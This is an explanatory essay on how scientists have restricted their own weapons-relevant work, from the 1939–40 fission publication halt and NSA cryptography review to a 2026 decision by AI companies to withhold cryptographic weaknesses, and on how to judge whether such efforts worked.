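# How academic researchers have policed their own weapons-relevant work, and whether it worked

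## What scientists have tried and how to tell whether it worked

Scientists and engineers have supplied much of the knowledge behind modern weapons, and since 1939 some of them have tried to limit what they supply. They have withheld papers, turned down military money, testified against weapons programmes, written codes of ethics, pushed laboratories off campus and signed pledges. These efforts have ranged from nuclear fission to lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision on each attack. Self-governance means limits that researchers or their institutions set on their own work without a law compelling them to. The limits apply to weapons-relevant work, which is research that a weapons programme pays for or could directly use, whatever the researcher intends. Some of this work is dual-use research, which has both civilian and military applications. For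 example, research on weedkillers can also produce chemicals that strip the leaves from a jungle.

Researchers control their own labour and, within limits, what they publish, but seldom what a state builds. The mathematician Norbert Wiener declined to join the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that produced the atomic bomb, but he did other war work. After Hiroshima he wrote that his work had become part of something "over which I have absolutely no control". Bridger (2011) quotes him at the start of *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* and contrasts scientists' precise control in the laboratory with their powerlessness once the military took over. Wiener also worried that he did not know how to publish at all without arming whoever was strongest.

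Self-governance differs from government regulation in who makes the rules and what happens to people who break them. A scientist may go to prison for leaking secret research but loses at most the good opinion of colleagues for breaking a pledge. The distinction is less clear when a government threatens to regulate unless a profession regulates itself, which scholars call the "shadow of hierarchy". In *Self-Governance in Science* (2017), the lawyer and policy researcher Stephen Maurer notes that private actors then have little room to pursue their own wishes, because a government that cares enough to threaten usually knows what it wants.

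Ordinary protest is not self-governance, because a chemist who marches against a war is doing what any citizen can do, whereas one who turns down an army contract withholds something the army needs from chemists. Appeals to government fall in between. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists drew up guidelines for genetic engineering and looked to the federal government to regulate it. Maurer regards such petitioning as only a limited kind of self-governance, but he finds it interesting that the biologists held back certain experiments until the government could act.

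### The mechanisms

Researchers can withhold results to keep knowledge from a weapons programme. One author can do this alone, but the secret lasts only if every other group with the same finding also keeps quiet, so success depends mostly on rival laboratories and journal editors. Prepublication review replaces the individual decision with a procedure in which a committee or agency checks a paper for security risks before it appears. Withholding can slow a foreign enemy, but it does much less to restrain a researcher's own government, which may be funding the work or may already have the results.

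Researchers can reduce a weapons programme's supply of labour by refusing work or money. Refusal ranges from one engineer declining a job to thousands of physicists boycotting a funding agency, and it can raise a programme's costs, delay it or lower the quality of its staff. A non-participation pledge is a signed promise not to work on, or take money for, a named weapon or programme. It makes refusal public, so colleagues can hold signatories to it and newspapers can report how many people signed. A pledge may also help make a weapon disreputable among legislators and investors.

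Expert testimony is the mechanism closest to ordinary politics. It reaches a weapons programme through the legislators who vote on its funding, their staff, ministers and the public, so it can change a budget or a design even when nobody refuses to do the work. Scientists have special standing to judge whether a weapon will work, for example whether a missile interceptor can tell a warhead from a decoy, but a legislator can judge as well as any physicist whether the interceptor is immoral.

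A professional society that adopts a code can expel members who break it, but expulsion hurts only if membership or a licence matters to their careers. More often, a code gives employees something to cite when they refuse an assignment.

University rules have more force than pledges because administrators sign the contracts, so the rules bind even professors who disagree with them. A university can refuse classified research, whose results the state keeps from anyone without security clearance. It can adopt a civil clause (*Zivilklausel* in Germany), which commits its research to civilian or peaceful purposes. It can also divest a laboratory, giving up ownership or management so that the laboratory continues independently. These rules don't apply to research outside the university.

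### Four outcomes

An attempt can succeed in one respect and fail in the others. Four outcomes need separate evidence.

| Outcome | What would show a change | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct of those who joined | People turned down jobs or grants that they would otherwise have taken | Signatures from people who would never have done the work |
| Place where the work is done | A laboratory closes, leaves the university or loses its contracts | The same staff carry on under a new owner |
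| The programme's money, timing or design | A cut, delay or redesign that officials trace to the scientists | Cuts that fell on every programme that year |
| Whether the weapon is built | No state builds a weapon that was feasible and that some state wanted | A weapon that failed for technical reasons |

None of these guarantees the next. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave up a laboratory that designed missile guidance, but Bridger reports that the laboratory continued the same research. In the 1980s thousands of scientists refused money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme nicknamed Star Wars, but the Department of Defense still spent billions on it.

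### Why success is hard to judge

We judge each outcome against what would probably have happened if the researchers had not acted. Three things make this hard to estimate.

Displacement is the movement of refused work to other researchers, laboratories or countries that accept it. Princeton tightened its rules on classified research during the Vietnam War, and Bridger asks, "If not a Princeton scientist, then who?" She thinks the work went to a government facility or, more likely, a private firm, and she wonders whether the critics had pushed it to a place where they could no longer influence it. Displacement can also change the kind of person who does the work. Audra Wolfe's 2015 review of the book that followed the dissertation, *Wolfe on Bridger, 'Scientists at War'*, describes how defence laboratories in the 1970s came to employ younger and more compliant staff. Employers were shedding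 older scientists to save money, and people with moral doubts did not apply. Refusal may therefore leave a programme without the people who would have challenged it from inside.

Campaigns against weapons work often coincide with other causes of change. Elite American universities became less dependent on defence contracts after the campus protests of the late 1960s, but federal research money was also levelling off and then falling in the early 1970s. Bridger traces the policy of spreading grants beyond the established research centres to 1965, before the largest protests. James Katz, a scholar of science policy whom she cites, nevertheless concluded that the Pentagon took up the policy partly because antiwar pressure was making the leading universities reluctant to do military work. Protest may have hastened a shift that had other origins. Separating the effect of protest from those other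 causes requires dates, comparisons with campuses that had no protests, and the papers of the officials who made the decisions.

Other scientists declined and told nobody. *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, includes John Napier, the inventor of logarithms, who experimented with a new form of artillery around 1600 and kept the details secret. One reader commented that the record would show a better cannon if Napier had produced one, but nobody can tell how long his silence delayed one. Another added that if a scientist concealed a dangerous discovery perfectly, no one would know there had been anything to conceal. The surviving record therefore overrepresents public campaigns and leaks. Silent refusals were not necessarily effective, though, because in many of those cases too, someone else will have done the work instead.

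The same readers disagreed about whether delay is worth anything. One held that when the time is ripe somebody makes the discovery anyway, give or take a few decades. Another replied that a few years can matter a great deal in the middle of a war. The physicist Eugene Wigner took the first view of the hydrogen bomb. Bridger records that he believed it would have arrived by 1960 even without Edward Teller, its chief advocate. The United States tested its first such device in 1952, so even if the weapon was inevitable, Teller could have brought it forward by as much as eight years on Wigner's estimate.

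### When refusal bites

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and a weapons programme needs 50 of them, or one in twenty. If half the field signs a pledge not to work on it and keeps their word, the programme can still recruit from the other 500. It then needs one in ten of them to agree.

If the signatories are a fair sample of the field, they include 25 of the 50 people who would have taken the jobs. Only those 25 changed their conduct, because the other 475 signatories were never going to work on the weapon. The programme replaces the 25 from the 475 non-signatories who are still available, and it starts on time. In practice the pledge probably changes fewer than 25 careers, since people who dislike weapons work are the most likely to sign. With these numbers, the programme can fill every post unless more than 950 people refuse.

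That arithmetic overstates how many people the programme can hire, because some who have not refused still won't want the job. If only 8% of the remaining 500 want it at the going salary, 40 people apply and the employer must pay more to fill the last ten posts. So a large refusal can make a weapon more expensive without stopping it.

The outcome changes if six of the 50 posts require a skill that only ten people in the field have, and the rest of the team cannot proceed without it. If eight of those ten refuse, only two remain for six posts. The programme then stalls even though 99.2% of the field has not refused, whereas 500 refusals did not stall it under the earlier assumption. How long the stall lasts depends on how quickly the programme can train newcomers, hire abroad or find a design that avoids the missing skill. If training takes three years and the other routes are closed, the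 refusal delays the programme by about three years.

Whether refusal works, then, depends on the share of the *indispensable* people who refuse. It works when the skill is rare and slow to teach, when a deadline is close, or when the work needs equipment that only a few institutions own. It also has to hold in every country from which the programme can recruit.

Maurer describes a commercial boycott that worked for a time. In the 1930s the members of an American fashion guild, who made 60% of the country's quality women's wear, stopped selling to retailers they considered unethical. At least 12,000 retailers complied, more than half of them protesting that they had no choice, until the Supreme Court struck the scheme down. The guild's share was not much larger than that of the imaginary pledge, but most shops could not compete without its dresses, whereas a programme that needs only one researcher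 in twenty can proceed even if half of them refuse to take part.

### Two accounts of scientists' power

Bridger's history follows American scientists from the atomic bomb to Star Wars. She argues that physicists of the Manhattan Project generation worried about their own individual contributions to weapons and tried to persuade the government from within. During the Vietnam War the debate shifted to institutions, and younger scientists asked whether universities should take Pentagon money at all. Universities changed their contracting policies as a result, but she finds that the effects were ambiguous.

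Reviewing Bridger's book *Scientists at War*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans (2016) observes that scientists opposed defence policy more and more openly as their influence over it shrank. While they broadly supported the Cold War, they could win changes in policy, such as the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Once they objected to the policy itself, officials stopped listening, which made the scientists object more strongly. Bridger's explanation for the lost influence resembles the rare-skill example. As defence research spread to spin-off firms and less prestigious universities, the elite institutions lost their monopoly on the expertise the government needed.

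Hymans is not fully convinced. He points out that Bridger read the papers of elite scientists and so has little evidence that researchers at lesser universities had fewer scruples. He offers two rival explanations: professors lost power to administrators within their universities, and a religious revival weakened the public authority of science. The first is important for judging university rules because it would mean that faculty lost control on campus before they lost influence in Washington.

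Maurer is more hopeful. He argues that private rules often work, and that they rest more on economic power than on good intentions. To answer the objection that people cheat, he uses a model by the economist Carl Shapiro, in which a firm earns a premium for keeping a high standard but can make a quick profit by pretending to. The standard survives if customers catch cheats at once, or if the present value of future premiums exceeds the one-time gain. The model gives little reason to expect such rules to hold in weapons research, because colleagues cannot easily see who does classified work and a scientist's reward for abstaining is often small.

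Maurer also tried to organise such rules himself. Among biologists who were building a shared database of mutations, three people out of some eighty stopped a vote by calling it unethical. In a later attempt with synthetic biologists, who engineer organisms with artificial DNA, Maurer saw one dissenter prevail over almost two hundred colleagues. Companies that sell artificial DNA adopted a common standard for keeping dangerous genes from terrorists, and near-identical versions spread worldwide within three months of a large drug company's endorsement. These cases suggest that such rules are easier to block among academics than among firms with a powerful customer.

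Maurer's strongest example from science is the physicists' suppression of fission results in 1940, which he credits with blocking Nazi Germany's best remaining chance of a bomb. It was possible because nearly all nuclear physics papers in America passed through one editorial office. Maurer stresses that the American government then mostly ignored academic science and left it to govern itself. By the 1960s, when Bridger's scientists were working, the state was the main customer for much of their research and could take its money elsewhere.

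## Withholding results on fission and cryptography

Physicists kept fission results out of print in 1940, after trying and failing to do so a year earlier. Forty years later, American cryptographers accepted voluntary prepublication review, which changed very few papers. Both fields were small, and the American government had reason to fear what foreign readers might learn from either.

### Szilard's halt to publication

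In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, realised that a nuclear reaction could sustain itself, and perhaps explode, if it released more neutrons than it used up. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. The historian Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that the leading British physicists received him coolly. They thought his reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the elements he then had in mind, and they considered secrecy alien to science.

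News of fission reached New York in January 1939. A neutron can split a uranium nucleus, releasing energy. If the split also releases neutrons, they can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris, that he might later send a cable proposing a halt to publication. No cable came in the following weeks, and a letter from Fermi to Joliot did not mention secrecy. In mid-March, Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

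The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to delay publication.

Szilard's circle then tried to recruit the rest of the field. On 31 March, Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee who was a friend of one of Joliot's collaborators, cabled Paris to propose a plan. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support and expected the British journals to cooperate. Niels Bohr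 agreed to go along, although he doubted that a bomb was feasible or that anyone could keep the secret. A Washington group also studying uranium promised to hold its future papers, and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, joined too.

Joliot refused in a cable of about 5 April. He called the plan very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported that the Washington group had seen neutrons. This was a misunderstanding, because the Washington neutrons came from the fragments, seconds after fission, and were too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this, and Joliot replied that he would publish anyway.

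Weart gives several other reasons for the refusal. Joliot believed in open science, and the plan appeared to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, not from Fermi or Bohr. He expected someone to break the pact, and he needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power. He also doubted that private copies would stay out of German and Soviet hands. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account of the bomb project, gives the simpler explanation that one American letter had gone to the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the agreement. That letter was probably the Washington group's.

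The French paper that followed on 22 April put the number of neutrons per fission at between three and four. The Columbia estimate was about two, and the true figure is about 2.5. The difference mattered because a chain reaction continues only if one neutron from each fission causes another. It can lose only one neutron per fission if two are released, but 2.5 if 3.5 are released. Physicists in Britain and Germany read the French paper and warned their governments, and Weart thinks it may have prompted Soviet physicists to do the same.

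Weart concludes that Szilard came "within an inch of success" in halting publication. Silence would have kept the neutron count from the Germans until they measured it themselves, which few laboratories could do, but it would not have hidden the idea of a bomb, which was already in the newspapers. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, found that in 1939 it was common knowledge that fission had brought a bomb closer.

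### Breit's Reference Committee

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals continued to print papers on it. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to organise secrecy, and he suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications that would have established their reputations. At a committee meeting in late April 1940, an admiral responded by suggesting that the scientists censor themselves.

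In February Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold his own paper, which contained detailed calculations for a nuclear reactor. He then persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was in proof.

In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a more dangerous paper. Uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain one. Turner reasoned that uranium-238 inside a reactor would absorb neutrons and turn, in steps, into a new element that would also undergo fission. This was plutonium, which the United States later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium because they are different elements, whereas separating two isotopes of uranium is extremely hard. Szilard wrote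 back that his own paper was secret, implying an official policy that did not exist, and Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

The secret leaked within weeks. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley reporting that they had produced neptunium, the first step on Turner's route. They had not seen the connection between their work and fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

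Meanwhile, to make secrecy routine, the University of Wisconsin physicist Gregory Breit proposed in the spring of 1940 that the National Research Council review papers for all American scientific journals. Breit was a member of the council, which was the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences. The council set up a Reference Committee under the mathematician Luther Eisenhart to cover every field of military interest, and Breit chaired its uranium subcommittee.

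1. A journal editor who was unsure about a paper sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through Eisenhart.
2. Breit usually circulated it by mail to the other members: Jesse Beams, Lyman Briggs, George Pegram, Harold Urey and Eugene Wigner.
3. The members advised whether it should appear, and Breit told the editor.
4. Harmless papers went to print. Sensitive ones went only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish these eventually, with the original date and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

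Smyth reports complete cooperation. The arrangement still formally existed in June 1945, although by then most physicists had joined war projects and editors had almost nothing to refer. It was self-governance, because no law compelled an editor to send a paper or an author to withhold one. But Briggs directed the National Bureau of Standards and chaired the government's uranium committee, so Weart is not quite right to describe the arrangement as the work of physicists alone, "with no government participation".

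### The graphite measurement

The most important result the physicists withheld was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow ones are much more likely to split uranium-235. A reactor that runs on natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material whose light atoms slow neutrons through repeated collisions without absorbing many of them. Ordinary water slows neutrons quickly but absorbs too many. Heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier isotope of hydrogen, absorbs very few but is scarce. Graphite, a form of carbon, is plentiful, but a neutron needs roughly a hundred collisions with carbon atoms to slow down, so graphite is useful only if the chance of absorption at each collision is tiny.

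Szilard suggested graphite in July 1939. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, he thought an experiment might need 50 tons of graphite and five tons of uranium, costing around $35,000, which Columbia was reluctant to pay. The Army and Navy provided the first $6,000 in February 1940. That spring Anderson and Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Physicists express this as a cross-section, the effective target area of a nucleus, measured in barns. The figure usually quoted for the Columbia measurement is about 0.003 barns, which is close to the modern value of 0.0035 and was small enough for a reactor.

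In 1940 Szilard asked Fermi not to publish his measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, and Fermi lost his temper. The decision fell to Pegram, the physicist who oversaw the Columbia group. Pegram had judged secrecy hopeless in 1939, but this time he asked Fermi to keep the result secret.

In Germany, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured the neutron absorption of industrial graphite and reported their result in January 1941. Their figure was more than twice Columbia's, and they concluded that graphite would not work. From then on, Weart writes, the German project relied on heavy water and never obtained enough.

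The usual explanation for Bothe's error is that his graphite was impure. A boron atom has a neutron-absorption cross-section of about 760 barns, more than 200,000 times that of a carbon atom. Five boron atoms among a million carbon atoms therefore more than double the absorption, and industrial graphite can easily contain that many. If Bothe had read in the *Physical Review* that carbon absorbs half as much as he had found, he would have had good reason to suspect his sample.

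### Did silence slow the German project?

Maurer claims that the silence blocked a German bomb, but Weart writes only that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Historians of the German project, Mark Walker among them, give other reasons for the choice of heavy water. In Walker's account, another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced the problem to impurities such as boron and told the army. The army decided that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much, since it could get heavy water from occupied Norway. If so, German officials would have learned little from the Columbia figure. By early 1942 the army had also concluded that a bomb would not arrive in time to affect the war, and it left the work at laboratory scale.

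Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts in work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. She concludes in MIRI's *New report* that secrecy probably slowed the Germans, but that this may not have made much difference because their programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

The American timetable supports her. The Americans had their graphite result in spring 1940, started the first reactor on 2 December 1942 and tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945. A German team that read the result and matched the American pace would have had its bomb two months after Germany surrendered. The Germans could in principle have moved faster at the start than the Americans, whose government had approved only about $300,000 for uranium research by November 1941. But to keep up later, they would have needed an industrial effort that their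 army had declined to begin. The silence probably delayed German work on a reactor, but there is little evidence that it prevented a German bomb.

Withholding Turner's paper probably achieved less. The neptunium letter had already revealed the first step, and in July 1940 the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker independently told the army that a reactor could produce a new explosive element.

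Secrecy also misled America's friends. French physicists who escaped to Britain in 1940 favoured heavy water, and the British followed them and thought carbon unlikely to work. Weart believes the Columbia figure could have led them to a different approach too.

The silence may even have alerted the Soviet Union. In early 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov reportedly looked through foreign journals for responses to his own work on fission and noticed that American papers on the subject had stopped. He concluded that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin. The Soviet programme would probably have started without his letter, since Soviet spies had already obtained British reports. Still, anyone following the subject could have reached the same conclusion from the missing papers. Breit's committee let some harmless work be published, but too little to hide the gap.

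### Codes as munitions

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, did most of the advanced cryptography in the United States. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate secretly over an open line. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised a practical version, known as RSA. It works because two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but extremely hard to recover from their product. *Scientific American* described the system in August 1977, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report (Corrigan-Gibbs 2014).

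American export law treated cryptography as a munition. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference on cryptography. He warned that the institute and its authors might face prosecution for exporting "modern weapons technologies". Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the NSA said he had acted on his own, and that a Senate committee agreed.

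The letter did frighten people. MIT's lawyers advised Rivest to stop mailing his paper. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but told Hellman that if a court found him guilty, "we can't go to jail for you". He also advised against letting two graduate students present their own work, because the university could defend a professor more easily, so at the October conference Hellman presented their papers while they stood beside him on stage. Nobody was prosecuted, Rivest resumed his mailings, and the results came out despite Meyer's threat.

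Before the letter arrived, Hellman had tried to avoid the conflict by asking the NSA which topics to stay away from, but its staff would not tell him. The NSA could not explain its worries as freely as Szilard could explain to physicists why a neutron count was dangerous, because a list of sensitive topics would have shown foreign governments where to look.

The NSA also tried to influence research through grants. In April 1977 two of its officials told Fred Weingarten of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main government funder of basic research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over cryptographic work. The NSF's lawyers had already looked and found no such rule. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) records that Weingarten agreed to send the NSA proposals to review but said he would not accept secret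 objections. In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund the cryptographic part of his research. The next day the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, called to offer him NSA funding instead. Adleman feared that the NSA would classify his results, and he eventually received an NSF grant.

The NSA had missed a much bigger opportunity earlier, when it reviewed and approved the grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, the proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Even the country's best-informed reviewers could not recognise so important a result before it had been found.

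### Voluntary review by the NSA

An NSA panel gave Inman three options: do nothing, seek a law, or try voluntary cooperation. He sought a law first, but Congress and the Carter administration did not want more Pentagon control, so he turned to voluntary review.

In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group. Eight of its nine members came from academia, and the ninth was the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because members without security clearances could not judge how much secrecy the agency needed. The mathematician Landau writes in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that the NSA told the group it was also considering asking for legal powers. This is the "shadow of hierarchy" again, although Inman's failure to get a bill through weakened the threat.

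On 5 January 1981 the group approved a two-year trial. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who objected could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. No author had to submit a paper or follow the advice, and no journal had to enforce it.

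George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was the only member to dissent. In 1978 the Patent Office had ordered him not to disclose an encryption device he had invented, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, and had withdrawn the order within months after protests. Davida argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real codes. He feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. He wrote that the agency should do its job in "the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others". He also cited a Justice Department memorandum which had found it unconstitutional to use the export rules to restrain publication in this way.

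The scheme proved mild. Wallerstein reports that by 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, and that the authors and the agency reached agreement in both cases. Landau, writing at about the same time, counts 35 papers and "minor changes" to two. On either count, the agency questioned about one paper in twenty. Since the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year, a substantial share of authors must have taken part. Davida's fear of compulsion did not come true. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found that the NSA had asked for only a few changes since the scheme began and that there had been no lasting chilling effect on academic research.

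Low numbers could mean that the system was working well or that it had nothing to do. The NSA was not satisfied. It worried most about a "blockbuster" paper, a breakthrough that might slip through and do serious damage, and it expected the risk to grow as more researchers entered the field. A voluntary system offers little protection against that, because a researcher with a blockbuster has the most to gain from publishing.

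The council wrote in 1996 that the scheme was still in effect. But Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" after about a decade as uses for cryptography multiplied. Both may be right if the invitation remained open but authors stopped accepting it. Journals in other fields, including biology, have since tried similar reviews.

### How strong encryption spread

Knowledge of strong encryption spread almost at once, but people were slower to use it, and prepublication review had little to do with the delay. Inman recalled that the academics' ideas caught on more slowly than he had expected because, outside governments, "you had a supply but no demand for it."

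Banks were among the first large private users of encryption. They mostly relied on the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher the government issued in 1977. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1987 report to Congress, *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data*, noted that Citibank alone had more than 4,000 encrypted links overseas.

The government had more success in limiting how strong these products were. The NSA had pressed IBM, which designed the standard, to shorten its key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker must try, so the compromise made a brute-force search 256 times easier. In 1996 export rules still kept most products with keys longer than 40 bits on the munitions list, and a 40-bit key is about 65,000 times easier to find than a 56-bit one. *The NSA Papers*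 (Abernathy, 1992) made public written answers in which the NSA said it approved more than 90% of the export licences referred to it. That figure doesn't show how many companies weakened their products before applying, or never applied.

The US government slowed strong encryption mainly through standards and export licences, which restricted manufacturers. The NSA would have liked to stop RSA by blocking funding for the research, but by 2014 RSA protected most encrypted internet traffic.

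### Why the physicists kept quiet and the cryptographers did not

The difference depended more on how many separate groups could break the silence than on how many people worked in each field. Wallerstein describes cryptography in 1982 as a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and nuclear physics was no smaller. In March 1939 only the teams in Paris and New York had measured the neutrons from fission, and one refusal was enough to end the halt. By June 1940 the British, French and Germans had already stopped publishing, so Breit had to persuade only the Americans. The carbon figure was even easier to protect, because Pegram had only to ask Fermi to withhold it. Cryptography was harder to contain because anyone with a pencil and a computer could do the work, and Landau pointed out that American restrictions would not stop researchers abroad.

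The physicists also shared a fear of Nazi Germany. Many of those who pushed for secrecy were refugees from Hitler or his allies, and the fall of France persuaded most of the rest. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote to Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The cryptographers had no comparable enemy, and some saw the NSA itself as the threat. Hellman accepted that secrecy about codes had helped the Allies in the Second World War, but he argued that businesses and private citizens now needed to protect their data and that weak commercial codes endangered national security. On that view, publication strengthened the country, an argument no physicist could make for publishing results that would help Germany build a reactor.

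Control of the journals also mattered, but only when editors were willing to use it. Tate and his fellow editors cooperated with Breit. The engineers' institute went ahead with its conference despite Meyer's letter. The main professional society for computer scientists encouraged authors to send their papers to the NSA but did not ask whether they had, and the American Mathematical Society publicised the agency's request without endorsing it. Editors could not have stopped the results from spreading anyway. Hellman said that researchers blocked from publishing would "give 100 talks" before they submitted a paper.

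Physicists also lost less than cryptographers by waiting to publish. Breit offered to preserve their claim to priority, and the war soon gave most of them other work. A cryptographer who withheld a new code lost the chance to have others try to break it, and people come to trust a code when such attempts fail.

### The attacks withheld in December 2026

On 5 December 2026 the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers made the discoveries while testing unreleased AI models. In a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI both posted, the companies said that they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses. They had reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what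 to disclose and when.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the affected algorithms. The next day, Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the government had not named them either. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to resist future quantum computers.

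Anthropic had taken a different course in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on a new signature scheme and another on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. The company was willing to publish attacks that put nobody's data at risk, but withheld its methods when it found weaknesses in codes people relied on.

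Companies made the December decision, not academics. Breit's committee consisted mostly of university physicists, and under the 1981 scheme an author who disagreed with the NSA could appeal to a panel and was free to publish anyway. The joint statement mentions no outside panel. The companies also control the models that made the discoveries, whereas Szilard had no control over Joliot's laboratory and could only ask him not to publish. The companies said they were tightening security around their most capable models and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

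This secret also needs to last only until the owners of computer systems replace the weak cryptography, whereas nobody could change uranium to make it safe. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, but other organisations may take longer.

Two companies found such weaknesses independently within a few months, so a third group could probably do so too. The companies noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". Their announcements also told rivals that a search is worthwhile, which Flerov had to infer from missing papers. The companies could hardly avoid announcing the weaknesses, because people will not hurry to replace a code unless they hear that something is wrong with it.

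Giving so little detail also caused problems. Johnson describes online rumours that the main codes protecting banks and the internet were about to fail, and Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Withholding the results will protect people only if the world's banks, governments and companies replace the affected codes before someone else finds the same attacks.

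## Nuclear scientists' refusals and appeals, 1944 to 1963

Many of the physicists who had kept fission results secret from Germany in 1940 later helped build the atomic bomb. From 1944 some of them tried to limit what governments did with it. They opposed using it on Japan without warning, advised against the hydrogen bomb, refused to build nuclear weapons for West Germany and campaigned to end nuclear tests. Each decision belonged to a president, a chancellor or a group of governments, and the scientists' influence depended on whether those leaders still needed something from them.

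### Rotblat's departure

Marnham, in *Shadow of the Bomb*, names Max Born and Lise Meitner among the physicists who would have nothing to do with the wartime bomb project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined because he believed the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. He reached Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, in early 1944.

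In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb project, and he asked to leave. Security officers then produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that the file was false, but they still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

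Rotblat did not publish this story until 1985, and his biographer Andrew Brown thinks it is incomplete. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, summarises Brown's argument that the British partly pushed Rotblat out. Groves was uneasy about French scientists on the project who wanted to visit Joliot, by then a known Communist, in liberated Paris. James Chadwick, who led the British team, could calm the dispute by removing everyone who was not British, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. Brown's argument is compatible with Rotblat's account, since Chadwick may have been glad to release a man who wanted to go. Rotblat also told the physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who wrote about him in The New York Review of Books, that he left because of the news about Germany, not Groves's remark. That fits the dates, since he stayed for about eight months after the dinner.

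Joseph Rotblat's refusal to keep working on the bomb changed his career. He moved into medical physics and later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. His departure did not noticeably delay the bomb, which the Americans tested seven months later. It also could not set an example for his colleagues, because they did not know why he had left.

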